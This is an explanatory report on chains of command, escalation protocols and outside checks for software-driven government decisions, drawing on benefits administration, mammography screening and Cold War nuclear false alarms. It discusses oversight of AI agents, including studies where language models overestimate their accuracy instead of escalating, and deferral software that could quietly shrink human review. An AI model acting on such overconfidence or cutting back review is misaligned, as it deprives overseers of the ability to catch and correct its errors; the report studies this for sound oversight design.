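# Chains of command and checks and balances for algorithmic decisions in government

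## What do command, control and checks mean when software shapes a decision?

Governments use software to flag people, payments, trades and targets for official attention, and sometimes to act on them before any official has reviewed the case. The result may be an air strike, a night in jail, a stopped benefit or a halt in trading. Each of these decisions belongs, at least formally, to some office. A chain of command is the line of named officials through whom authority passes down to that office and accountability passes back up. The term is military, but a welfare department has such a line too, from the caseworker through the supervisor to the head of the agency. Checks and balances are an arrangement in which separate institutions, such as courts and legislatures, have the power to limit what the others do.

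Both ideas took shape around human decision-makers. A program holds no rank, nobody can discipline it, and it often belongs to a company.

### Command and control

*Command* (2024), an Australian Defence Force doctrine manual for officers, defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Only an individual can hold it, never a group. Control means monitoring what those subordinates do and correcting it, and the manual lists its elements as direction, feedback, information and communication. For example, a commander issues an order, staff compare the reports that come back with the plan, and the commander changes the plan if the two no longer match.

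American officers have not always separated command from control. Swain and Pierce (2017) recount in *The Officer at Work* that a 2003 US Army manual treated command as an art and control as a science, and that its 2011 successor combined both under the term "mission command". The Army later brought back the phrase "command and control" because, as Colonel Rich Creed put it in the US Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, it "is still fundamental to the art and science of warfare".

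The separation between command and control is worth keeping for software. *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (Kott and Alberts, 2017) applies it to forces that mix people and machines. Command sets goals, priorities, rules and constraints and assigns roles, while control adjusts actions as the situation changes. The paper's estimates of what machines can do are out of date, but the division between command and control does not depend on them.

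Suppose a benefits agency buys a program that scores claims for likely fraud. Command means deciding that the program may suspend payments, on which kinds of claim and up to what sum. Control means counting how many suspensions turn out to be mistakes and changing the settings in response. A minister who authorises the program but never sees the error count has command without control, while an analyst who sees the errors but cannot change the settings has only part of control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". Its definition of controllability includes both parts of control, the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and the ability to take corrective action.

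### What an official can hand down

Delegation means handing a power to decide to a lower official, or to a system, within stated limits. Whoever delegates the power remains accountable for how it is used. Under the US Army's *AR 600–20* (2025), the regulation on command policy, commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. They may assign parts of that responsibility to subordinates and hold them accountable for those parts, but they keep overall responsibility.

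The Australian version is even stricter. Commanders answer for what happens under their command even if they did not know about it, contribute to it or do anything wrong. The manual's example is a 2017 American raid in Yemen in which a US serviceman died and there were between four and twelve civilian casualties. The general in charge of US Central Command had not been on the ground, but he told a public hearing that he accepted responsibility for all of it.

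Criminal liability requires more than accountability within the service. According to the Australian Defence Force's summary of the Australian criminal code, commanders are liable for a subordinate's breach of the law of armed conflict only if they knew of it or were reckless about it, and then failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power. A program that misidentifies a target is not obviously a subordinate committing a breach, so a commander could be fully accountable within the service for a machine's error without being criminally liable for it.

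In 2019, the states party to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that the systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. Article 36 (2019), a British group that campaigns on weapons, quotes these principles. The convention's expert group on autonomous weapons kept the principle that accountability cannot be transferred to machines in its negotiating draft of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), and extended it to responsibility. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the group's chair told delegates that the report contains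 measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few states had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone.

Being accountable means explaining a decision, bearing its consequences and putting right what went wrong, and a program can do none of these. The rule that the machine is not to blame is therefore sound, but it does not identify which person is responsible. If six officials and a contractor all contributed to a decision, each can still blame the others.

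### Advice, automatic decisions and the loop

Decision support software produces advice for an official, who formally decides. In an automated decision, the software's output takes effect without an official deciding that case. Common terms for a person's role in these systems refer to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces a result and acts on it.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. For example, a program recommends stopping a claimant's benefit, but the benefit stops only if a caseworker reads the recommendation and signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless someone intervenes. Software in a city's traffic control room changes the signals while an operator watches the screens and can take over a junction. With a human out of the loop, no person is involved after the system is activated. A tax agency's computer adds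 a penalty to a late return and posts the notice to the taxpayer without any official reading it first.

One system can occupy all three positions. The fraud program might flag claims with nobody watching, delay payments while a supervisor watches, and need a signature before it ends a benefit. Describing the person's place at each step is more accurate than labeling the whole system.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They criticise this definition, which follows the way regulators tend to think, because it hides the many other ways people affect a system. Somebody wrote the tax agency's penalty rule and somebody else switched it on, so humans made choices even when they were "out of the loop". Their larger criticism is of what they call the MABA-MABA trap (from "men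 are better at, machines are better at"), in which policymakers respond to a weakness in an algorithm by adding a person but don't examine the combined system. They also distinguish the jobs that a person in the loop might have, such as correcting errors, giving reasons, showing respect to the person affected, or slowing the process down. A reviewer who does one of these jobs well may be useless at the others.

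An override is a person's decision that differs from what the system recommended or did. How useful a right to override is depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it fails to flag. Experiments are needed to determine how often reviewers catch errors.

### Five things a chain must fix

An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, but it omits most of what matters when software shapes a decision. Any working chain of command has to settle five points, and the benefits agency can illustrate all of them.

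1. Who may decide. The agency names a grade of caseworker who may suspend a payment. Kott and Alberts would give decision rights to people with the competence for the decision, the ability to deal with others involved and access to the information it requires. A caseworker who sees a score of 87 and nothing else fails the last condition.
2. Within what limits. Suspensions last at most thirty days, say, and never touch a disability payment. The military counterpart is engagement authority, the power to order an attack on a particular target, which a senior officer can grant for some kinds of target and withhold for others.
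3. What sends a case upward. A trigger is a measurable condition, such as low confidence or high expected harm, that takes the case out of the caseworker's hands. The escalation protocol is the full rule: which cases go up, to whom, how fast, and what happens if nobody answers. What the system does in that silence is its default action, and somebody has to choose it. If the default is to suspend, every absent supervisor costs a claimant money.
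4. Who can stop the system. Overriding one result is a different power from switching the program off, and the person who first notices a fault often holds only the first.
5. Who answers afterwards. This has to be a named office, settled before anything goes wrong, with access to the records it would need to explain the decision.

An agency can get one of these points right and another wrong. It may name its decision-makers carefully but give nobody below the minister the power to shut the program down. Or it may design a good trigger for sending cases to an official, but the official may have no time to read them.

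### Why a hierarchy is not a check

In 1943 Allied planners proposed to drop the US 82nd Airborne Division on Rome. Its commander, Matthew Ridgway, thought the plan would waste his soldiers' lives. According to Swain and Pierce, he took his objection up to the theatre commander, General Sir Harold Alexander, and persuaded him to send two men to Rome first. One of them, Maxwell Taylor, radioed back that conditions were bad, and the mission was called off when troops and aircraft were already on the runway.

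The chain of command worked well that day because Alexander agreed to listen. Ridgway had been ready to lead the drop if he lost the argument, and an officer who accepts orders could hardly have done otherwise. All the ways a hierarchy corrects itself depend on superiors like this. Superiors set standards, inspect, retrain and punish. Subordinates can warn them, but the warnings go to the people whose plan is in question. AR 600–20 directs soldiers to use the chain of command when they raise problems with their leaders.

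An external check is a body outside the hierarchy, such as a court, an auditor or a legislature, that can examine, block or reverse the hierarchy's decisions. Its defining feature is that the hierarchy cannot overrule it. If the officials under scrutiny could dismiss, reassign or defund the person scrutinising them, or set the finding aside, the arrangement is supervision, whatever its title. Many offices fall in between. A US inspector general, for example, investigates from within a department and reports to both its head and Congress, but the president can remove the inspector general.

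Supervisors, auditors and courts also have different powers. An auditor can usually examine decisions and publish findings but not reverse anything, while a court can quash a decision only if someone brings a case, and neither runs the agency. A supervisor has the advantage of knowing the work and being able to act the same day. Internal correction and outside checks do different jobs, so an agency with a lot of one may still lack the other.

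Checks also differ by timing. The table sorts some common ones, taking "use" to mean the system's working life.

| | Inside the hierarchy | Outside the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Testing; senior review, the approval by top Pentagon officials that US policy requires for certain autonomous weapons | A statute that forbids or limits the system; a legislature's refusal to fund it |
| During use | A supervisor's override; the two-person rule, under which two authorised people must independently agree before an action proceeds | A judge's refusal of a warrant; a court order that suspends the system |
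| After use | Internal appeal; inspection; discipline | Judicial review; a published audit; a legislative inquiry |

The two-person rule is on the left because both people usually answer to the same superior. It guards against one person's error or malice but offers little protection against a bad order from above.

The harder a harm is to reverse, the earlier a check must come, and the more the top two rows matter. A court that finds a benefit was wrongly stopped can order back payment, which still helps even though it is late. Money can only partly compensate for time in jail, and no court can reverse an air strike. Outsiders have the least information in the top two rows because nobody has complained yet.

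### What software changes

Human officials make individual mistakes that vary from case to case, whereas a program applies one rule to every case and repeats any mistake in it. If a caseworker decides 20 claims a day and the program decides 20,000 overnight, a rule that is wrong for one claim in a hundred will have harmed 200 households by morning. Checking the whole batch by hand in a day would take 1,000 caseworkers. The Australian Defence Force's rule of thumb is that one person can effectively command between three and seven subordinate organisations; at seven caseworkers to a supervisor, the agency would also need 143 supervisors. At this scale, review of every case soon becomes nominal. However, a court or legislature can examine a single rule, which it could never do with the private habits of judgement of a thousand caseworkers, and one correction then applies to every later case.

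Fast decisions are especially hard to supervise through a hierarchy. Adding layers of command slows information moving up or down, as the Australian manual warns, and removing layers leaves each commander with more to watch. Kott and Alberts expected machines to adjust their actions much faster than people, who sometimes stall while they wait for higher approval, and expected people to struggle to understand and trust such fast adjustments. Each case referred upward loses some of the speed for which the agency bought the system, and courts take longer still.

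*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026), a preprint that compares thirty government uses of AI, divides opacity into a technical problem and an institutional one. The technical problem is that people cannot readily trace how a machine-learning model reached its result, and the institutional problem is that nobody can tell who is responsible for that result. Solving one does not solve the other, so an official who has to answer for a decision needs both a better explanation of the model and a clear list of responsible officials.

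In Dedyaev's view, private vendors make the institutional problem worse because relying on them widens gaps in information and limits independent audit. Vendors are also outside the chain of command. Swain and Pierce quote the US Marine Corps' list of what command consists of: precedence over those commanded, the power to issue directives, and the authority to inspect and discipline. A benefits agency has none of these over a supplier's engineers, only a contract with the supplier. Yet an engineer who picks the score at which a claim counts as suspicious is setting rules and constraints, which is what Kott and Alberts mean by command. The engineer may do this without any official knowing there was a choice to make.

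The White House has tried to close part of this gap for national security systems. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system on which their personnel depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the chain of command against interference after delivery, but it does not address a threshold that the supplier set beforehand and nobody in the agency examined.

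When software proposes or makes a decision that can kill, jail or impoverish people or move markets, who holds the authority? When must the case go to someone higher, and who outside the hierarchy can stop or undo the result? Armed forces have worked on these problems the longest and with the most at stake, but they are built on obedience and have the weakest outside checks. Courts, markets and benefits offices have outside checks but often lack a clear chain of command. Which of the military's answers would work in these civilian settings?

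## How does an escalation protocol for an automated system work?

Suppose the benefits agency's program proposes to suspend a claimant's payments. An escalation protocol written months earlier determines whether an official reads the proposal before it takes effect. The protocol has to specify what triggers escalation, who receives the case, how long they have to respond, what happens if they don't, what is recorded, and who can stop and restart the program. The agency and all its figures below are fictional.

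### What sends a case upward

The simplest trigger for escalation is low confidence. The program estimates how likely each proposal is to be right, and any case below a set level goes to a person. Expected harm needs a separate trigger, because a proposal that the program rates as likely to be right could still be disastrous if wrong. Armed forces use a version of this second trigger when they refer a strike to a more senior commander because the expected civilian casualties exceed a set number.

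AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, need triggers for both low confidence and serious consequences. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if any of three conditions holds: its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Under this rule, an agent that is 99.9% sure must still ask before it permanently deletes a file. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, adds a trigger for an agent that is stuck in a loop or has used up its permitted number of steps.

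Unfamiliar input needs its own escalation trigger because the system's confidence scores are least reliable there. A program trained on claims from salaried employees may assign high confidence to its decision on a courier who works through an app, even though its training data included no one like her. The test for unfamiliarity can be crude, such as checking for a new version of the form or a type of job missing from the training data.

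Disagreement between two systems is an attractive trigger for escalation because it requires no estimate of confidence, but it works only if the systems make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on the multiple-choice questions of one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The errors of more accurate models were more closely correlated, even when the models came from different companies. An agency that buys two good models from different suppliers may therefore have less protection than it expects.

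The models' errors overlapped more on questions of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, but at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, whereas an escalation trigger can use the disagreement. If any disagreement sent the question to a person, the only errors to escape review would be among the 1.6% of questions that all fifteen got wrong, though people would have to review a great many questions.

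### When is a review worth its cost?

Where to set the threshold is a problem that C. K. Chow worked on in 1957 and again in 1970, for machines that recognise characters and other patterns. His reject option lets a machine decline to classify an item, at a fixed cost, when its chance of error is too high. Applied to the agency, the reasoning is short. Let p be the probability that the program's proposal is wrong and C the cost of a wrong decision. Letting the proposal stand then costs pC on average. A review costs k in official time, and if officials get such cases wrong at a rate r, it costs a further rC. The agency should escalate when pC > k + rC, which is the same as

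p > k/C + r.

In an invented example, a review costs k = 50 and a wrong decision costs C = 5,000. If the reviewer never errs, the agency should escalate any case with more than a 1% chance of error. If the reviewer errs 5% of the time, the threshold rises to 6%, because a review must lower the chance of error by more than 1 percentage point to justify its cost.

If C rises to 500,000, the threshold for the perfect reviewer drops to 0.01%, so almost every case is escalated, but the threshold for the reviewer who errs 5% of the time drops only to 5.01%. When the potential harm is very large, a stricter threshold therefore achieves little unless the agency also finds better reviewers. The error rate r must be measured on escalated cases. These are usually the hard ones, so a caseworker's average error rate over all cases will be too low.

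The rule depends on a sound estimate of p, but the agency only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. In the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the machine may answer once it is more than 80% sure, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Chow assumed that these probabilities were known. As *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) recounts, Fumera and colleagues later showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case. An agency has another reason to want several thresholds, since wrongly stopping a payment and wrongly making one do different amounts of harm.

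Language models are poor at estimating the probability that their own answers are correct. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks drawn from recorded human decisions, including loan approvals and content moderation. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. When the models weren't told how accurate such predictions tend to be, they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the model-and-task conditions. When they were told, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, while Llama 3.3 70B was so cautious that its fitted threshold was above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold.

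DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju further trained one small model to work out the expected cost step by step. It then made the right choice in nearly every test where the prompt gave an accuracy figure. Without one, it made up a figure, usually too high, and it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when a wrong answer cost four times as much as a review. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derived the same threshold for a small model that hands over to a larger one, and proved that the excess cost depends on how well the estimate of success matches reality. So the agency should measure p on its own past cases before it argues about the threshold. Setting C is a matter for the chain of command, because deciding how much weight to give a wrongful suspension or arrest is a choice about values that no engineer has the authority to make.

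### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes that the machine's chance of error varies from case to case but the reviewer's does not. Learning to defer is a family of methods that let both vary. The developer trains a program on past cases and human experts' decisions on them, so that it learns both to classify cases and to predict where the expert will do better. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the basic version, in which the program hands over a case whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as its own. This is the rule above with a separate r for every case and a k of zero. An agency would need a k above zero because officials' time is not free.

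Most recent work tries to model human reviewers more realistically, for example by accounting for fatigue. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their own method tracks a reviewer's recent accuracy and sends the reviewer fewer cases when it drops. They tested it on image labelling, with simulated reviewers who followed the accuracy curves of three real people, and the whole system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary learning to defer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds upper and lower limits on the person's workload, but it also relies on simulated fatigue. Neither method has yet been tested with working officials.

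A program that escalates fewer cases when it rates the official as unreliable reduces human oversight, and if the program is the one at fault, no official will see those cases to catch its mistakes. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also the risk that employers will use the accuracy records to monitor staff. In a chain of command, an official's supervisor decides whether that official is unfit to make decisions. It would be safer for the software to alert the supervisor, who can bring in a fresh reviewer.

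Escalation can make reviewers less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three standard methods for choosing which cases to escalate pass on rare kinds of case far more often than common ones, so reviewers see an uneven mix. They also asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People given an even mix got 72% of the smooth galaxies right, compared with 62% for people given a set that was 90% smooth, apparently because long runs of the same answer led them to doubt their own judgement. The effect may differ in size for caseworkers, who know their subject better than these volunteers knew galaxies. An agency can still warn reviewers, at no cost, that the mix is uneven, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest.

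A more basic objection is that handing the whole case to an official wastes information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the program has access to one feature of a case and the expert to another. Each alone is right half the time, so no way of dividing the cases between them does better than half, but a prediction based on both features would. This is a reason for an agency to sometimes ask an official a narrow question ("did the employer confirm the dates?") and leave the rest to the program. Doing so weakens accountability, though, because the official who answered the question has not decided the case.

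### Who receives the case

An escalation protocol should send cases to different people depending on what triggered the escalation. A case with doubtful facts should go to a caseworker who can telephone the claimant, while a case with high expected harm should go to someone with the authority to accept that harm. Unfamiliar input should also reach whoever can change the program's rules, because many similar claims may follow. Nuclear warning centres call several commanders into a conference at once, since there is no time to consult them one by one. Every protocol needs a named office, a deputy for when the office is empty, and a recipient with the power to say no.

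The person who receives the request also needs more than a score. *A2H* requires the message to include the reason for the request, the context, and the input the agent needs.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, argues that the state should own the software that routes cases and holds the escalation thresholds, and should keep both functions out of the supplier's model. The paper's reason is that a supplier can update its model at any time, and if the model contains the thresholds, an update could change which cases reach an official without anyone in the chain of command approving the change.

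### How many cases can officials read?

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agency's program handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates 4% of them, or 400. At 15 minutes each, these take 100 hours to review. If a reviewer has six productive hours a day, the agency needs about 17 reviewers. With only ten, it has 60 hours of review time a day. Either each case gets nine minutes, or 160 cases a day go unread and the backlog reaches 800 after five working days.

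Nine-minute reviews will probably raise the reviewer's error rate, r, and a backlog will certainly raise the cost of escalating a case, k, because waiting has a cost too. If each day of delay costs 100 and the queue is two days long, k rises from 50 to 250, and the threshold for a reviewer who errs 5% of the time rises from 6% to 10%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the best threshold depends on the length of the queue, because each escalated case also delays the cases behind it. The paper assumes that experts are always right, so the benefit of escalating will be smaller in practice than in its model.

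An escalation threshold that changes with the length of the queue is efficient, but it may be hard to defend in public administration. Two claimants with identical files would get different treatment because one applied in a busy week. An agency that wants to treat like cases alike has to keep the threshold fixed and vary the staffing, which requires planning the two together. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) considers a system where unresolved cases join separate queues by type and a human agent can serve only one queue at a time. Managers of such a system also have to decide which queue waits.

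### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer catches some of what the first one misses. If each misses a share m of the errors and their misses are independent, both miss m². If their misses have a correlation of c, both miss

m² + c·m(1 − m).

Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses 10% of errors. Two reviewers whose misses are independent will together miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they will miss 5.5%, and if it is 1, they will miss 10%, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first didn't. Two officials who had the same training and see the same screen will tend to miss the same errors, more so if the second can see that the first has already signed off.

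*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading language models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These figures are only rough guides to c, because forecasting errors differ from missed mistakes. Used in the formula, they imply that two people would jointly miss about 2% to 4% of errors and two language models about 8%, so replacing the second official with a second model would give up most of the benefit.

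Even good second reviews may cost more than they save if every case gets one, but they may still be worthwhile for the riskiest cases. Suppose the agency's 400 escalated cases contain 40 errors, and one reviewer misses four of them. A second, fully independent reviewer would catch 3.6 of the four, saving 18,000 at 5,000 per error, but 400 extra reviews at 50 each would cost 20,000. If the riskiest 100 cases contain 30 of the errors, a second review of those cases alone would cost 5,000 and save 13,500, or 6,750 if c is 0.5.

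Breast cancer screening has tested this kind of routing on a large scale. In many programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, with a consensus conference or an arbitrator where necessary (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either double reading or a system in which software scored each image first. One radiologist read images with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). The software-supported system detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with double reading, with no significant rise in false alarms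 and 44.2% less reading work (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*).

The trial is strong evidence that concentrating second readers on risky cases can save labour without losing accuracy. The evidence that the routing caused the extra detections is weaker, because the software also gave the radiologists decision support. The software group had 12% fewer cancers appear between screening rounds, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. A radiologist also looked at every image in the trial, whereas 9,600 of the agency's cases a day get no human reader.

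### What happens if nobody answers

Deadlines have to be set by working backwards from the moment the decision takes effect. If the agency's payment run closes at four o'clock and a deputy needs an hour, the first official must decide by three. Otherwise the case goes to the deputy, and if the deputy hasn't decided by four, a default action applies. That action must not depend on anyone being available.

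*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a simpler arrangement for long tasks, in which the agent pauses, notifies a person and resumes when that person approves. There is no deadline, so the agent waits indefinitely if nobody responds. That is fine for deleting files, but it is a poor rule when a family is waiting for rent money.

Doing nothing is usually the safest default when the proposed action is hard to reverse. Stock exchanges take this approach when they halt trading after a sharp fall. It is dangerous when delay causes harm, as when someone needs an ambulance or a missile is approaching. The effect of doing nothing also depends on what the program proposes. It keeps a claimant's money coming if the proposal is to suspend a payment, but leaves the claimant without money if the proposal is to approve a new claim. The protocol should therefore define the default by its effect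 on the person concerned.

Letting the program continue when no official responds suits small, reversible decisions, such as the order in which letters go out. But a fault that makes the program flag thousands of cases will also overwhelm the officials, so the program acts without review when its proposals are worst. In the queue model of Saketos and colleagues, cases cannot be escalated when the queue is full, so the program's own answer stands. An agency could easily end up with the same default without anyone choosing it.

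Handing the case to a duty officer keeps a person in charge, and for urgent and irreversible decisions there may be no acceptable alternative. But a duty officer at two in the morning may know little about the case. If that officer errs 20% of the time, then under the rule above the program should escalate only when its own chance of error exceeds 21%, and for most cases the officer's decision would be worse than the program's. One remedy is to let the duty officer hold a case until morning but not decide it, so that the officer needs to judge only whether the case can wait.

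### The record, and the power to stop and restart

Wei and Shu would have the system log the model and its version, the inputs, the rules that fired, how people responded, and the outcome. Timestamps and unanswered requests also matter. An approval that took four seconds, for example, is evidence about the quality of the review.

The cases that the program does not escalate are the harder problem. Saketos and colleagues point out that the program gets no feedback on these cases because they never reach an expert, so an estimate that is too optimistic can persist indefinitely. The agency can address this by sending some of them to reviewers anyway. If it drew 100 of its 9,600 unescalated cases at random each day, reviewing them would take 25 hours, the work of about four more reviewers. The agency would learn how often the program is wrong when it is confident, and the mix of cases that reviewers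 see would be less lopsided.

The record should inform the decision to stop the system. The system can halt automatically based on a simple count, for example when the share of escalated cases doubles from 4% to 8% within a day, which would require 200 hours of review that the agency does not have. Junior staff should also have the power to stop it, because a caseworker who sees the same absurd suspension for the third time knows about the fault before the director does. Stopping too readily does some harm, but it is normally smaller and easier to repair than the harm from stopping too late.

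The agency also needs a plan for when the program is off. Its staff cannot take over the work, because 10,000 cases at 15 minutes each would need 417 reviewers. Wei and Shu point out that a system that always shuts down when something fails may be safer than one that carries on, but it leaves its owner unable to operate if there is no substitute. They recommend planning a degraded mode and staying able to return to an earlier version of the model. In degraded mode, the agency might continue existing payments, begin no new suspensions, and assign its 17 reviewers only to claimants who have no other income.

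Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it. The halt does little if the caseworker who pressed the button, or a manager under pressure to clear the backlog, can restart the system by pressing it again. A named senior official should have to sign for the restart, with a written account of the fault and a test on the cases that revealed it. For the first few days after a restart, the agency should also lower the threshold and read more of the output, because the old estimates of p came from a faulty program.

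## What did nuclear warning and air defence show about automation in a chain of command?

The benefits agency can hold a doubtful case until morning, but officers who watch for a nuclear attack have about half an hour at best to decide what to do, and air defence crews sometimes have a minute. Both groups rely on computers to find the threat, and official records describe what happened in each field when something went wrong.

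### The nuclear warning ladder

At the end of the 1970s, US satellites detected the heat of rocket motors while radars tracked the missiles. The two kinds of sensor relied on different physical effects, so a false signal in one was unlikely to appear in the other. Four command posts evaluated the data: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US–Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and its alternate site in Maryland.

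Warnings escalated through three formal conferences, each with more senior people than the last. In their Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted how often officers had called each conference.

| Conference | Who takes part | Purpose | Times called, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Decide whether the data show a threat to North America | 3,703 routine; 147 for possible threats |
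| Threat assessment | Adds senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and begin protecting forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | Adds all senior personnel, including the president | Final step if the threat persists | 0, and never before |

The routine conferences dealt with heat sources that resembled a launch, or with changes to the sensors. Possible threats came up about twice a week. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, lists five threat assessment conferences because it includes a second alarm in June 1980. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the afternoon of that alarm, records that officers kept it below that level, so the correct count is probably four.

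Two of the four conferences concerned real objects. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In October 1979 a west coast radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, was on that call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his superior that the Pentagon duty officer should "technically" have opened another call to bring in the national security adviser, the defence secretary and the country's top general. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

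He was right about the missile but departed from the protocol. Odom commented that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but could have offered only data too uncertain for a confident decision. Sending a case upward brings in someone with more authority, who may know no more than the person who sent it.

### November 1979 and June 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass attack meant for testing entered NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and detected none. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within a minute, and the threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six. (The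 Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes.) The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that by then ten fighters had taken off, and that the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president aboard.

Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Hartinger (1980), the general in command of NORAD, was less certain a few months later. His investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

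The next serious alarm, at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, had a different cause. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later many more. Its officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launch. The duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines anyway, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screens also began to show an attack, according to Brown's next memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

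Officers at every post soon concluded that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The false data came from NORAD's method of testing its lines. It continuously sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see what they were sending. Using the same format for a line check and a warning of nuclear war was a larger mistake than the chip failure, although newspapers and officials made much of the chip, which cost 46 cents.

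The escalation protocol added another problem, because an official could not inform senior people without also raising the readiness of forces. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident, so that everybody would know there was no threat. But calling the conference automatically triggered precautions. Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft left the ground after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming.

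Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. A software patch installed after the first alarm failed to stop it, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and gave its officers a display of what they were transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's warning should be compared with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. In 1985 GAO put the cost of the repairs at over $16 million. GAO also found that false events were still occurring and that computers at different commands still processed data differently.

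Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because trained people evaluated the data at every step. But GAO testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued that the same alarms could have ended worse during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test, according to a summary by the National Security Archive. I think Sagan's point still holds, because the senators' evidence comes from nights when nothing else was happening.

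The formal record also leaves out a telephone call. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, quoted by the National Security Archive, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, and the hour of the call fits that day's alarm better. On either date, a warning nearly reached the president through private telephone calls, although nobody had convened a missile attack conference.

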